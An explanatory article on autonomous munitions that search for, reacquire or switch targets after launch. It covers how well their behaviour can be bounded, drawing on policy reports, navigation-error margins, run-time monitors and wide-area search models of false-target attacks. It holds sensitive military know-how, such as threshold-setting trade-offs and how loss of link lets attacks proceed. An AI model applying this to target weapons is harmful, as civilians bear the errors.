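# Autonomous munitions that search for and switch targets after launch: how far their behaviour can be bounded and predicted

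## What these munitions do after launch

Some missiles and small expendable aircraft select their target only after launch. A crew sends the munition towards an area, where it uses its sensors to search for anything that fits a stored description and attacks what it finds without a further human decision. If it loses the target on the way in, it may find that target again or switch to another. The crew usually knows what kind of object the munition will hit, but often not which one. States have met since 2014 under the United Nations convention on conventional weapons to discuss what limits such weapons need.

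Munitions that search for targets after launch are older than the debate about them. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, former US deputy defence secretary Robert Work (2021) starts his history with the Mk-24 "Fido", an air-dropped torpedo of 1943 that used underwater microphones to find and follow German submarines. Loitering munitions, expendable armed aircraft that can wait over an area before they attack, came in the 1980s. *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*, a Brookings commentary by the journalist Kelsey Atherton, says they were a response to radar-guided anti-aircraft missiles, which had shot down more than 200 US aircraft in Vietnam. An unmanned aircraft could hunt the radars without risking a pilot. Loitering munitions have since spread well beyond that role, and Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering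 Munitions and Unpredictability*, cite research that puts manufacturers in as many as 24 states.

### One flight, step by step

The Harpy, an anti-radar loitering munition from Israel Aerospace Industries, is a useful example because its target profile is simple. A target profile is the sensor pattern that a munition treats as a target. For the Harpy, this is a set of radio frequencies. The crew chooses the frequencies and the loitering area before launch. These settings form part of the munition's operating envelope, which is the stated area, time, target types, environment and number of attacks within which it may act.

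The munition is launched from a canister on a vehicle and mainly has to navigate until it reaches the loitering area, where it begins its search. According to Watts and Bode (2023), in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue*, it looks there for the preset frequencies and, if it finds a match, can home in on the source and destroy it with nobody supervising at that moment.

Before an anti-radar munition attacks, its receiver has to detect a signal and its software has to match that signal to the target profile. The seeker (the sensor that steers the munition) then locks, which means that the guidance follows one source and ignores the rest. A munition that works by camera or radar image goes through the same steps with a shape or heat pattern instead of a frequency, and Brookings points out that each step can go wrong. Unusual weather can defeat the camera, the software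 can mislabel what the camera records, and the program that flies the last approach can misjudge the distance. In an anti-radar munition, the comparison with the target profile is the least trustworthy step, because any other transmitter on the same frequency as an enemy air-defence radar matches that frequency equally well. A real seeker may use more features of the signal than the public descriptions mention, but any other transmitter that shares those features would still match.

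Radar crews who fear an attack may switch off their radar, which removes the signal the munition was following. According to media reports collected by Watts and Bode, the Chien Hsiang, a Taiwanese munition that closely resembles Harpy, can then abort the attack and go back to circling. Officials at its manufacturer say it can loiter over a distance of more than 500 km in case the radar comes back on. If the same radar does come back on and the munition attacks it, this is reacquisition, meaning that the munition's own sensors have found a lost target again. If a different radar on a matching frequency comes on first and the munition attacks that one, it has switched targets, meaning that it has moved from one target to another after launch without a new human decision. A seeker that goes by frequency alone may be unable to distinguish these cases. The software runs the same routine in both,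 and only someone who knows where each transmitter was could determine afterwards whether the munition had switched.

Designers can also plan a switch. The Harpy NG, a later version with longer endurance and a seeker that covers more frequencies, can carry instructions to attack a secondary target or ditch in a designated area if it fails to find its designated target. This means a person has at least considered the alternative before launch, unlike with a munition that simply attacks the next match. The flight ends in an attack, or in a crash or self-destruction when fuel or permitted time runs out.

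Most of this account comes from brochures, press releases and news reports, because Watts and Bode did not watch tests or handle the weapons. They ask readers to treat their entries as indicative. The account also describes what the munitions can do, which may differ from how armed forces use them. It is unclear whether anyone has fielded Harpy in its autonomous mode.

### Lock before launch and lock after launch

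Many guided missiles never go through this sequence on their own. The pilot or gunner sees the tank or ship, points the seeker at it, waits for the lock and fires. Detection and comparison therefore happen before launch, with a person looking, and the missile only has to track one object during its flight. A missile that locks on after launch is given a target profile and an area to search, and it carries out every step from detection onwards without the user's control.

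The difference grows with flight time. Brookings compares Harpy with HARM, an American anti-radar missile that a person directs at its target. HARM flies for about four and a half minutes and has a range of about 55 miles, while Harpy can search for two and a half hours and cover more than 300 miles. The manufacturer now gives nine hours, perhaps because of later upgrades. Even at two and a half hours, Harpy flies over thirty times as long as HARM, which gives radars more time to switch on, switch off or move, and other transmitters more time to enter the area.

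A missile locked onto a target before launch effectively becomes one that locks on after launch if it loses that target and its software allows it to search again. The gunner's care in choosing the original target then no longer protects anything else nearby. Definitions of autonomous weapons do little to clarify the distinction either. Lundgren and Wood (2026) observe in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that under the most widely used definition, a weapon that selects and engages targets without further intervention once activated, anti-radiation missiles and even landmines already count as autonomous.

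### The main families

Anti-radar loitering munitions have the easiest sensing task because a working radar gives off a strong signal. The Mini Harpy, a newer member of the Harpy family, reportedly attacks transmitting radars fully autonomously with its radio seeker, but needs an operator's guidance when it uses its camera against targets that give off no signal.

An anti-ship missile's target can move while the missile is in flight. The radar-guided Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which the US Navy fielded in the early 1980s and later retired without using it in combat, flew along a bearing to an estimated range. If it found nothing there, it began a search pattern to cover what Work describes as the area of uncertainty, meaning everywhere the ship could have reached at top speed since launch. After half an hour, a ship that makes 30 knots can be anywhere within 15 nautical miles of its last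 known position, an area of about 700 square nautical miles. After an hour the area is four times as large, and any other ship inside it is a possible target.

Wide-area search munitions look for vehicles on land. The US military developed one small munition of this kind, LOCAAS, after the 1991 Gulf War to find mobile missile launchers. It could fly up to 70 miles, search an area of 62 square miles and destroy anything whose signature matched its library of approved targets. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. US forces did use a related munition with a shorter range, the CBU-105, in Iraq in 2003. This bomb releases 40 small "skeets" over a group of vehicles, and each skeet picks its own target using laser and infrared sensors.

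Anti-armour missiles can search for their own targets or attack one that a person has marked. Brimstone, a British air-launched missile, carries a small radar in its nose. The original version could fly towards armour that the crew had not seen, search for it, and compare the radar returns with a stored signature. A later version added a laser seeker, so that someone can mark a particular vehicle for it to attack.

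Drones with onboard terminal guidance are the newest family. Typically a pilot flies the drone by video and marks an object on the screen, and software then tracks the object during the final approach, when jamming or terrain often cuts the radio link. This is close to lock before launch because a person chooses the object. However, the choice comes late in the flight, and the software may still switch by mistake from the marked vehicle to a similar one beside it. Bode and Watts found that manufacturers advertise most loitering munitions as needing an operator's approval for each strike. They found references to artificial intelligence for only two of the 24 munitions they catalogued, the Russian Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2, though their sources end in early 2023.

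### Where, what kind, and which one

Discussions of control over these weapons tend to treat three questions as one: where and when the munition may act, what class of object it may attack, and which individual object it will attack.

A user can set where and when a munition operates by drawing a box on a map and setting a time limit. The class of object is harder to specify, because the munition relies on a profile of the class the user has in mind, and that profile may also match a false target (an object that is not a lawful or intended target). The user still chooses the class and can check that choice before launch. If the munition locks on after launch, however, nobody chooses the individual object. That depends on what is in the box, the order in which the munition encounters it, and what is visible or transmitting at the time.

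*Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) describes three practical measures that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed in 2020. They are control over the weapon's parameters, such as the type of target; control over the environment of use, for instance by limiting the weapon to certain locations; and control through human–machine interaction during use. Limits on target type and location restrict what class of object the weapon can attack and where, but only human interaction can control which individual object it attacks, and only while the operator has a working link and enough time to use it.

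Limits on place and class determine the individual target only when exactly one object in the box matches the profile and no other match arrives before the attack. This depends on what is in the box, and no property of the munition guarantees it. It is also harder to be sure of as the box grows and the flight lengthens. Work reports that the Pentagon dropped LOCAAS because its leaders judged the risk of unintended attacks too high, especially with larger search areas and longer missions, even though the weapon had both a bounded box and an approved target library.

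How much it matters which object the munition attacks depends on what else could match its target profile. A commander who releases a CBU-105 over a tank column has chosen the column, which is why US policy counts the weapon as semi-autonomous. Which tank a given skeet hits may not matter, but the uncertainty matters a great deal if a civilian lorry with a hot engine has joined the column. Bode and Watts conclude that sensor-based targeting on munitions with growing range and endurance appears to have made it less predictable "where, when, and against whom force is used". The exact place and time of an attack within the search area depend on which object is attacked, so a user who cannot predict the object cannot predict the place or time either.

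### Reliability, predictability and understandability

Reliability is how often the munition performs as specified under stated conditions. Predictability is how well its users can anticipate what it will do and strike in the circumstances of use. A munition can have either quality without the other. The glossary in *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) ties predictability to the question "what will the system do?" and notes that a failure can be predictable. For example, a munition whose battery always dies in severe cold is unreliable in winter, but anyone who knows about the battery can predict the failure.

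*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a report from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), starts from the requirement that an AI system should do what people expect, for reasons they can understand. It distinguishes two kinds of predictability. Technical predictability concerns whether a system performs its task as consistently as it did in testing or earlier use. Operational predictability concerns how far people can anticipate its individual actions in the field.

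Technical predictability is similar to reliability but not the same. A seeker that finds its target in 80% of trials and 80% of combat flights has mediocre reliability but high technical predictability. Even technical predictability is hard to achieve. *Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), a later UNIDIR study, argues that autonomous systems cannot always be expected to match their test performance in real use, and that some of their failures are inevitable but impossible to anticipate.

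Understandability is how well a given person can grasp how the system works and why it did what it did. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, stress that predictability and understandability both vary with the user's knowledge and the environment, so neither can be measured once for a weapon and printed in its manual. They also want people to be able to work out after an attack why the system behaved as it did. This is difficult with expendable munitions because the warhead destroys the seeker and any data in its memory, unless the munition transmitted the data first. Understanding how a munition works also does not tell a user what it will hit. This is true even of Harpy, whose rule (attack a source on these frequencies in this area) is about as easy to understand as a targeting rule can be.

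A hypothetical case shows how a reliable munition can be unpredictable. A search area contains four radars of one type, all within the target profile. The munition attacks a matching radar in 98% of flights, both in trials and in the field. The crews switch the radars on and off at times the user does not know, and the munition is equally likely to find any of the four. The user can be 98% confident that it will attack a radar in the area, but the chance that it will attack any particular one is 24.5%. A perfect munition would raise that chance only to 25%.

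Suppose that one of the four is a civilian air-traffic radar whose signal happens to fit the profile. About a quarter of flights then end in an attack on a false target, and in each the munition has met its specification. The share is probably higher, because military crews who suspect an attack switch off their radars, while an air-traffic radar keeps transmitting. A munition that breaks off and circles whenever a signal disappears will therefore tend to end up attacking the radar that stays on. The user would learn this from a survey of what else transmits in the box, not from more test flights of the munition. A smaller box might exclude the air-traffic radar.

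## Limits built into the munition and how they are enforced

Engineers can work out some of a munition's behaviour before it flies by asking, for each built-in limit, what the munition has to measure and what it will do if the measurement is wrong. Brimstone and SLAM-ER, two missiles with publicly described limits, are useful to compare.

The original fire-and-forget Brimstone missile searches for a class of object. *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon* (Mulholland, 2006) lists the missile's settings: a target position, the distances at which its radar seeker starts and stops searching, a self-destruct distance and an attack mode. Army Technology describes the start distance as a way to limit collateral damage, since the missile does not search the ground it crosses before that point. It then looks for vehicles inside what CSIS, a Washington think tank, calls a "kill box". MBDA's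 *2023 BRIMSTONE datasheet* still lists fire-and-forget as one of three modes.

SLAM-ER, an American land-attack missile with an infrared camera, looks for a particular object. The War Zone's *Drone Warfare's Terrifying AI-Enabled Next Step Is Imminent* groups it with missiles that are programmed before launch with one target or a few alternates. Such a missile typically searches a specific area and aborts if it finds no close enough match. The crew can also steer SLAM-ER's final approach over a datalink. Because planners already know where the target is, the search area can be small and may contain nothing else that looks similar, in which case a recognition error is more likely to waste the missile than to send it into the wrong building. However, matching the building does not show who has moved into it since the planners chose it.

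### Limits on place, time and number

A search area is meant to stop attacks outside a boundary. This works only if the software checks the target's position as well as the munition's, because a munition near the edge can otherwise lock onto something beyond it. The target's position is harder to measure. Suppose an anti-radar munition flies 1,000 m above flat ground and receives a signal from 10 degrees below the horizon. The transmitter appears to be about 5.7 km ahead, but if the measured angle is wrong by up to one degree either way, the true distance could be anywhere from 5.1 to 6.3 km. The estimate improves as the munition gets closer, so the software should repeat the check during the approach.

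An exclusion zone is a part of the search area where the munition is not allowed to attack, such as the area around a hospital. It protects only places that someone has identified and entered correctly, and a fixed zone cannot protect something that moves, such as an ambulance or a fishing boat.

A time-out is the easiest limit to enforce, because even a cheap quartz clock drifts by less than a second in an hour. It limits how outdated the crew's knowledge of the area can become. It also shortens the search, which gives the munition fewer chances to meet a false target, but it does not protect against a mistake in the first minute.

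US policy requires limits on both time and place. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, testing must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a timeframe and area that match what the commander and operator intend. A weapon that cannot do this must end the engagement or get more input from the operator. Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, notes that the 2023 revision added the geographic limit to the original's time limit, and that it asks for "sufficient confidence" in these results where the original told the department to "ensure" them. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered another update within 90 days, but Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, found no public evidence by November of whether the Pentagon had made it.

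A munition with one warhead can attack only once, so the number of attacks is partly limited by the hardware. In a salvo, the munitions also need a way to share out the targets. Mulholland describes a column mode in which each Brimstone takes the nth target in a line, where n depends on the number of weapons and the order of release. In area mode, the missiles generate different search areas from the same target position. Column mode works only if the software recognises the vehicles correctly as well as counting them correctly. If it counts a civilian lorry as part of the column, one missile may attack the lorry, and others may attack different vehicles from the ones the crew expected.

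A munition that reaches its limits without attacking still has to come down. Self-destruction avoids leaving a live warhead on the ground, but it depends on a working fuze, and the debris falls on whatever is below. Flying to a safe impact point avoids the danger from falling debris if the munition has enough fuel and accurate enough navigation to get there, and if the place is still empty.

### How navigation error shrinks the permitted area

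Every geographic limit depends on the munition's estimate of its own position. If an enemy jams satellite navigation, the munition may have to rely on inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. The software adds up these measurements to estimate how far the munition has moved, so small errors accumulate.

Take an invented loitering munition that must stay inside a square with sides of 10 km. When it loses satellite navigation, its position error is at most 10 m in any direction, and the error then grows by up to 0.5 m every second. After t seconds, the largest possible error in metres is:

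e = 10 + 0.5t

The munition also needs room to turn. An aircraft flying at speed V and banked at angle φ turns in a circle of radius V²/(g tan φ), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 50 m/s and 45 degrees, the radius is about 255 m. A munition flying straight at the boundary must therefore start turning when its estimated position is e + 255 m inside it. This shortens each side of the permitted square by twice that distance.

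| Time without satellite navigation | Largest position error | Margin at each edge | Side of permitted square | Share of original area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 10 m | 265 m | 9.47 km | 90% |
| 30 minutes | 910 m | 1,165 m | 7.67 km | 59% |
| 60 minutes | 1,810 m | 2,065 m | 5.87 km | 34% |
| 120 minutes | 3,610 m | 3,865 m | 2.27 km | 5% |

No permitted area remains after about 2 hours and 38 minutes, so the munition must end its flight before then. Exclusion zones must grow by the same margin. For example, the radius of a 500 m zone around a hospital must increase to 1,665 m after half an hour.

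These figures depend on the assumed drift. If a sensor misreads acceleration by a constant amount, the position error at first grows with the square of time, so doubling the time quadruples the error. Drift might also stay below 0.5 m per second on only 95% of flights, in which case up to one flight in twenty could exceed the margin. False satellite signals are a more serious problem because the receiver may report high accuracy while the position is wrong by kilometres. *Type-safe Monitoring of Parameterized Streams* (2026) gives code that checks whether an autonomous aircraft stays inside a four-cornered boundary, using the position, speed and accuracy that the GPS receiver reports. False reports could therefore produce a wrong result even if the code had no errors.

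### Limits on what the munition may attack

No sensor measures whether a vehicle is military, so the recognition software scores each match with the target profile, and the munition may attack only if the score is above a threshold. The War Zone points out that a user in a high-stakes war might set the threshold low to get more attacks, while a user under pressure to spare civilians might set it very high. A higher threshold usually means fewer attacks on false targets but more missed targets. It can't guarantee that no false target is attacked, because the software can give a false target a high score, especially in conditions unlike those the designers prepared for.

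A position limit relies on navigation sensors, which also make mistakes, but their error can be measured in metres. If designers can put an upper limit on that error, they can move the boundary inwards by the same distance. They have no similar way to add a margin against mistaking a lorry for a missile launcher.

Limits on measured quantities can still rule out some false targets. An anti-ship missile that rejects anything shorter than 100 m would reject most fishing boats but not a large merchant ship. Similarly, a frequency limit prevents an anti-radar munition from attacking transmitters on other frequencies.

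A priority list sets which match the munition attacks first, such as a launcher before a lorry. It depends on the same recognition software, and it ranks targets without excluding any of them. If the munition finds no launcher, it attacks the lorry, so designers who want to protect lorries have to take them off the list. Designers also have to decide how long the munition should ignore lorries while it looks for a launcher. If it attacks a lorry only when fuel runs low, then to predict the target, users also need to know how much fuel will be left when each vehicle comes into view.

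### Run-time monitors

The main flight software may be too complex to check completely. Designers can therefore add a run-time monitor, a simple, separately checked program that overrides the main software when the munition is about to break a limit.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, built such a monitor for the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter. It uses a mathematical model of the aircraft and a backup manoeuvre, in this case a level turn of 180 degrees. The monitor repeats four steps during the flight:

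1. It reads the aircraft's current position, speed and orientation.
2. It predicts the path that the aircraft would follow if it started the backup turn now.
3. It finds the smallest safety margin on that path, h, which also takes account of whether the aircraft completes the turn.
4. It mixes the pilot's command with the command for the backup turn. The backup turn gets a weight of λ = e^(−βh), where β is a positive constant, and the pilot's command gets the remaining 1 − λ.

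When the margin is large, λ is close to zero and the pilot flies normally. The backup turn has a weight of about 5% when βh is 3 and about 50% when βh is 0.7, and it takes over completely when the margin is zero. The intervention is therefore gradual, whereas many older systems switch abruptly to a backup manoeuvre.

Singletary and colleagues rely on a theorem showing that the aircraft will stay within its limits if it starts in the safe region, the backup turn works as assumed and the model is accurate. The model treats the aircraft as a point mass and ignores wind. Ignoring wind could be a poor approximation for a slow munition, since a 15 m/s wind is almost a third of a 50 m/s airspeed.

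In five flights in September 2024, the monitor completed all 14 test points, even when the pilot tried to break the limits. The tests covered altitude, a geographic boundary and g-force, the load a pilot feels in a turn. The measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the aircraft responded to commands with a slight delay. An engineer who needs a hard limit would have to set the monitor's limit slightly below it.

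A monitor for a munition would also have to control the warhead. It could withhold the arming signal unless the time and the estimated target position were both within the operating envelope. It would have to act early, because below a certain height in the final dive no turn can avoid the ground. After that, the monitor could only stop the warhead from exploding, and the impact could still kill someone.

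### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program or design has a stated property in every case the proof's assumptions cover. A small monitor is much easier to verify this way than the rest of the software. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes monitors that flew on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center and warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. The developers proved that the monitors' generated code was correct, but relied on tests and measurements as evidence that the monitors would not crash and would use only a bounded amount of time and memory.

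For a munition, engineers might prove that the monitor never sends the arming signal when the estimated target position is within a chosen margin of the boundary, but the proof would not show that the margin was large enough. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes the general point that verification holds relative to the models, specifications and assumptions that engineers fix at design time, and that some thresholds have to come from testing.

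Proofs about target type are weaker still. Engineers can prove that the munition never attacks when the recognition score is below 0.95, but they cannot prove that it never attacks a civilian lorry, because they would need a mathematical definition of every civilian lorry in terms of raw sensor readings, and no such definition is available. The recognition software is also too large for formal methods to handle easily, since they scale poorly to AI models with millions of parameters (*Computing on the Fly*, 2026).

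Designers can also add monitors that check during operation whether the design-time assumptions behind a proof still hold, as *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes. A munition could compare its satellite and inertial positions and end the search if they differ by too much. It could not check in the same way that the search area contains no civilian lorries, because it would need the recognition software to find them.

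### Abort links and loss of link

An abort link lets a person call off an attack that the built-in limits allow. This helps only if the person can see enough to recognise a mistake while the munition can still turn away.

Suppose a munition dives at 60 m/s and cannot avoid impact in the last 300 m. Its camera has a 20-degree field of view and produces an image 640 pixels wide. At a distance of 2 km, an 8 m lorry seen from the side is about 7 pixels long, probably too few to tell whether it is civilian. At 500 m the lorry is about 29 pixels long, but the operator has only about three seconds left to stop the attack. The video delay, the operator's decision and the return signal must all fit into that time. An anti-radar munition without a camera cannot send a picture.

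The link may also fail before the operator can use it. The War Zone puts the range of line-of-sight control at about a dozen miles in many cases and usually far less. The link often drops during the final approach, which may be just when the picture becomes clear enough to be useful.

A lost link prevents an attack if the munition needs a person's permission to strike, but lets the attack go ahead if the munition strikes unless a person tells it to stop. The War Zone describes drones that respond to a lost link by returning to a preset point or by circling while they try to restore contact. A drone that can search for its own targets needs no link and, like the Harpy NG, could divert to a preset secondary target if it found none.

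An older version of the US Department of Defense directive strictly limits semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. If communications fail, the weapon must not select and engage targets that an authorised operator has not already selected. Even this limit depends partly on how well the munition recognises its target, because a munition that loses sight of the selected vehicle behind a building may pick up a similar one instead. To rule this out, a designer would have to prevent the munition from reacquiring targets without a communications link.

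If a munition needs permission to attack, an enemy can stop the attack by jamming the link. This gives armed forces a strong reason to let munitions continue without a link, especially where jamming is common.

### A legal envelope enforced in hardware

Blycha and colleagues propose putting limits like these on a dedicated chip. Before launch, a control system sends the vehicle a "legal envelope" of machine-readable rules from the approved mission plan. The chip checks each manoeuvre against these rules and blocks any that would break them, with or without a link. If contact is lost, the vehicle's authority to act ends at the limits set in the plan. A commander can revoke that authority earlier, but the order takes effect only once it reaches the vehicle.

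The paper uses a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains as its example and leaves lethal autonomous weapons for a later paper. According to the paper, the architecture still needs a formal specification and a threat model that covers how its enforcement component behaves when it cannot reach the control system.

Dedicated hardware may make the rules harder to bypass, but the chip still depends on the accuracy of its inputs. The proposed limits to load before launch include area, period and target class. A chip can check area and period against the navigation system and a clock, but it has to rely on the recognition software for target class. Blycha and colleagues leave it to the commander and the legal officer to judge whether an attack is lawful. They also accept that a weapon with such a chip would still need a legal review, a state's check that a new weapon can be used lawfully.

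One suggestion is that some types of attack could require separate approvals from a commander and a legal officer. If the munition has no communications link, both would have to approve the attack before launch, when neither may know which object the munition will find.

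## Mathematical models of search among false targets

A commander may be able to estimate how often a munition will attack the wrong object, even without knowing which object it will find. From the late 1990s, researchers at the US Air Force Institute of Technology built mathematical models for making such estimates. They modelled wide-area search munitions such as LOCAAS, which the US military developed to find mobile missile launchers.

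*Lockheed Martin LOCAAS*, last updated in 2006, describes the munition as a 45 kg aircraft with a small jet engine and a laser radar, which could loiter for about 30 minutes at 230 m. According to *Scaling up wide-area-search-munition teams* (2009), the original version flew a preprogrammed search pattern until it found a target or ran out of fuel. In a test in March 2003, a complete LOCAAS searched for a target and destroyed it on its own. Its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, later added a satellite link so that an operator could intervene, because a fully autonomous attack was undesirable in many tactical situations. Aviation Week's *LOCAAS named top priority, plans data link demo* called the technology the Air Force's top priority in armament development, but said its future might depend on putting a person in the loop. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported a successful flight with an operator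 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Military Periscope's *Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS)* lists the programme as cancelled.

In *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic*, Rosario (2007) traces the models to a 1998 paper by David Jacques and Robert Leblanc. They objected that analysts' traditional measure of a munition, its probability of kill, does not account for the difficulty of searching tens of square kilometres for the target. While searching, the munition may overlook the target or attack something else first.

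### One warhead and one target

Suppose a munition with one warhead sweeps a search area once. The area contains one real target, which is equally likely to be anywhere in it, and false targets scattered at random. If the munition reaches the real target, it recognises it with probability r. Let m be the average number of false targets it would accept as real if it flew over the whole area without attacking. For example, if there are 25 false targets and the software accepts 2% of them, m is 0.5.

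The models assume that false targets follow a Poisson distribution, which means that the position of one has no influence on the position of another. The chance that the munition has met no acceptable false target after covering a fraction x of the area is then e^(−mx). To attack the real target at that point, it must have met no acceptable false target earlier, and it must recognise the real one. Averaging over all the places where the target could be gives:

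P(real target attacked) = ∫₀¹ r e^(−mx) dx = r(1 − e^(−m))/m

The munition attacks nothing if it fails to recognise the real target and meets no acceptable false target anywhere in the area:

P(no attack) = (1 − r)e^(−m)

All remaining flights end in a false-target attack. *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Kish, Jacques and Pachter, 2005) derives these results for a fixed recognition threshold; the notation here is simpler. If the real target has left before the munition arrives, only false targets remain, and the chance of attacking one is 1 − e^(−m). This follows from a formula in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* (Jacques, 2002) for the chance of searching an area without a false-target attack.

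The table shows the results for a munition that recognises 90% of real targets.

| m | Real target attacked | False target attacked | No attack | False target attacked if the real one has gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 86% | 5% | 9% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 23% | 6% | 39% |
| 1 | 57% | 39% | 4% | 63% |
| 2 | 39% | 60% | 1% | 86% |

The last column is higher because the munition often uses its warhead on a real target before it reaches a false one. When the real target is absent, the munition keeps searching. Out-of-date intelligence therefore nearly doubles the chance of a false-target attack at the two lower values of m.

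The size of the search area matters as much as the quality of the software, because m is the number of false targets per square kilometre that the munition would accept, multiplied by the area. Jacques, who had managed a demonstration programme for a search munition, calculates that in a 50 km² area the chance of success begins to fall rapidly when this number exceeds about 0.01 per km², or m = 0.5. FAS's *Critical Targets*, a LOCAAS briefing slide, advertises a search of up to 100 square nautical miles by four munitions, or about 86 km² each. At the same illustrative rate of 0.01, each munition would have an m of about 0.86. A munition that recognised 90% of real targets would then attack a false target on about 35% of flights if the real target was present, and on 58% if it had gone.

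Using more munitions can raise both the chance of attacking the real target and the chance of attacking a false one. If four munitions divide a 50 km² area between them, the one whose part contains the target has less ground to search before reaching it. The chance of attacking the target rises from 71% with one munition to 85% with four (again with r = 0.9 and 0.01 acceptable false targets per km²). The other three search ground with no real target and, unless something stops them, attack any false target they accept, so the chance of at least one false-target attack rises from 23% to 36%.

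Jacques also compared his formulas for pairs of munitions with a computer simulation, and the results differed by less than 6%. This suggests that the algebra is right. It is weaker evidence that the formulas would hold on a real battlefield, because the simulation used almost the same assumptions as the formulas about where objects are and how the munition recognises them.

### What happens when the threshold moves

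So far r and m have been separate numbers, but a designer cannot choose them independently, because lowering the recognition threshold raises both. Engineers describe how the two rise together with a receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. Kish and colleagues use a curve on which the share of false targets accepted, q, is:

q = r / (r + c(1 − r))

The constant c measures how well the sensor and software distinguish real targets from false ones. At c = 1 they cannot distinguish them, so q equals r. Kish and colleagues use c = 100, so the odds of accepting a false target are one-hundredth of the odds of accepting a real one. In their main example, the munition would meet 25 false targets on average if it covered the whole area, so m = 25q. The second and third rows of the table below are their calculations, and the other two are calculated from the same formulas.

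| Real targets recognised | False targets accepted | Real target attacked | False target attacked | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.4% | 28% | 9% | 63% |
| 56% | 1.3% | 48% | 20% | 32% |
| 72% | 2.5% | 53% | 32% | 15% |
| 90% | 8.3% | 38% | 61% | 1% |

The munition attacks the real target most often when its threshold is set so that it recognises about 72% of real targets. Lowering the threshold to that level reduces missed targets but increases attacks on false ones. Lowering it further increases both, because although the munition is more likely to recognise the real target on meeting it, it more often attacks a false target first. A high recognition rate in a brochure therefore doesn't show that the threshold is well set unless the brochure also gives the rate of false acceptances and the number of false targets assumed.

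The second row is the best available if planners allow false-target attacks on no more than 20% of flights. Compared with the third row, this cap lowers the rate of successful attacks by about five percentage points and reduces false-target attacks by more than a third. Planners still have to choose the cap, and the model is of little use for that because it treats all false targets alike. Kish (2005), in *Establishment of a System Operating Characteristic for Autonomous Wide Area Search Vehicles*, includes civilian objects, decoys and objects of little military value in the category. He raises the possibility of an autonomous weapon destroying a school bus, but the model counts this the same as hitting a decoy.

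Sometimes no threshold can meet a commander's requirements. Kish gives the example of a commander who wants more than a 50% chance of attacking a target and less than a 30% chance of attacking any false target. The target is somewhere in a heavily defended area where false targets are much denser in some parts than in others. Kish finds that the munition can't meet both requirements, even if the threshold can change during the flight. A commander who learns this before launch can choose another weapon, wait for better intelligence or shrink the area.

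A changing threshold also makes the munition harder to predict, because it might ignore a lorry in the tenth minute of flight and attack the same lorry in the twenty-ninth. With no cap on false-target attacks, the mathematically best plan is to lower the threshold throughout the flight until, shortly before the end, the munition accepts every object it meets. Rosario calls this a "go-for-broke" tactic, because a single-use munition that has not attacked by the end of its flight is wasted. That is reasonable if the only aim is to hit the target, but it treats a harmless crash as a failure.

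Changing the threshold during the search gains little when the target is equally likely to be anywhere and false targets are evenly spread. Kish and colleagues find that the best changing threshold is at most 3.4% better than the best fixed one in their example, and that it changes less during the search as the cap gets tighter. A designer who fixes the threshold for predictability therefore gives up very little. The case for changing it is stronger when false targets are unevenly spread. In Kish's example, the munition is more selective where false targets are dense and less selective where they are sparse.

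### Searching again for a lost target

These models assume that targets stay still. Kish leaves out moving targets but says that they will eventually need attention. The formula for an absent target can still give a rough estimate of what happens when a munition loses a moving vehicle and tries to reacquire it.

A vehicle that can travel at speed u in any direction may be anywhere within a circle of radius ut after t seconds. At 10 m/s, this circle covers 0.28 km² after 30 seconds and 4.5 km² after 120 seconds. Suppose that the munition would accept 0.1 false targets per km², and that the vehicle has disappeared into a tunnel or a garage. If a is the number of acceptable false targets per unit of area, a search of the whole circle ends in a false-target attack with probability:

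P = 1 − e^(−aπu²t²)

This gives about 3% after 30 seconds and 36% after 120 seconds. The figures fall to about 1.5% and 21% if the vehicle is still in the circle, equally likely to be at any point, and the munition recognises it 90% of the time. Each of these attacks is also a target switch, since the munition had been following something else.

The risk at first grows with the square of the time since the munition lost the vehicle. In an ordinary sweep, m grows in proportion to time because the munition covers ground at a roughly constant rate. A limit on total flight time may therefore be reasonable for a sweep but is a poor limit on reacquisition. LOCAAS could fly for 30 minutes, so a munition that lost its target in the fifth minute could keep searching for another 25 minutes without exceeding such a limit.

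A separate time limit would have to start when the munition loses the target. With the figures above, the search would have to start within about 40 seconds to keep the chance of attacking a false target below 5% if the vehicle has gone, and within about 18 seconds to keep it below 1%. If the vehicle could travel twice as fast, both limits would halve. Recognition software that cut false acceptances to a quarter would only double the time allowed.

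Even these figures are optimistic, because the vehicle keeps moving during the search. At the search rate Kish uses in one example, 5 km² per minute, the munition needs about 54 seconds to cover the 4.5 km² circle, and by then the vehicle could be anywhere in 9.5 km². If the munition starts searching more than about 66 seconds after losing a vehicle that travels at 10 m/s, it can never cover the whole of the growing circle. It may still find the vehicle by chance, but the longer it searches, the more false targets it meets.

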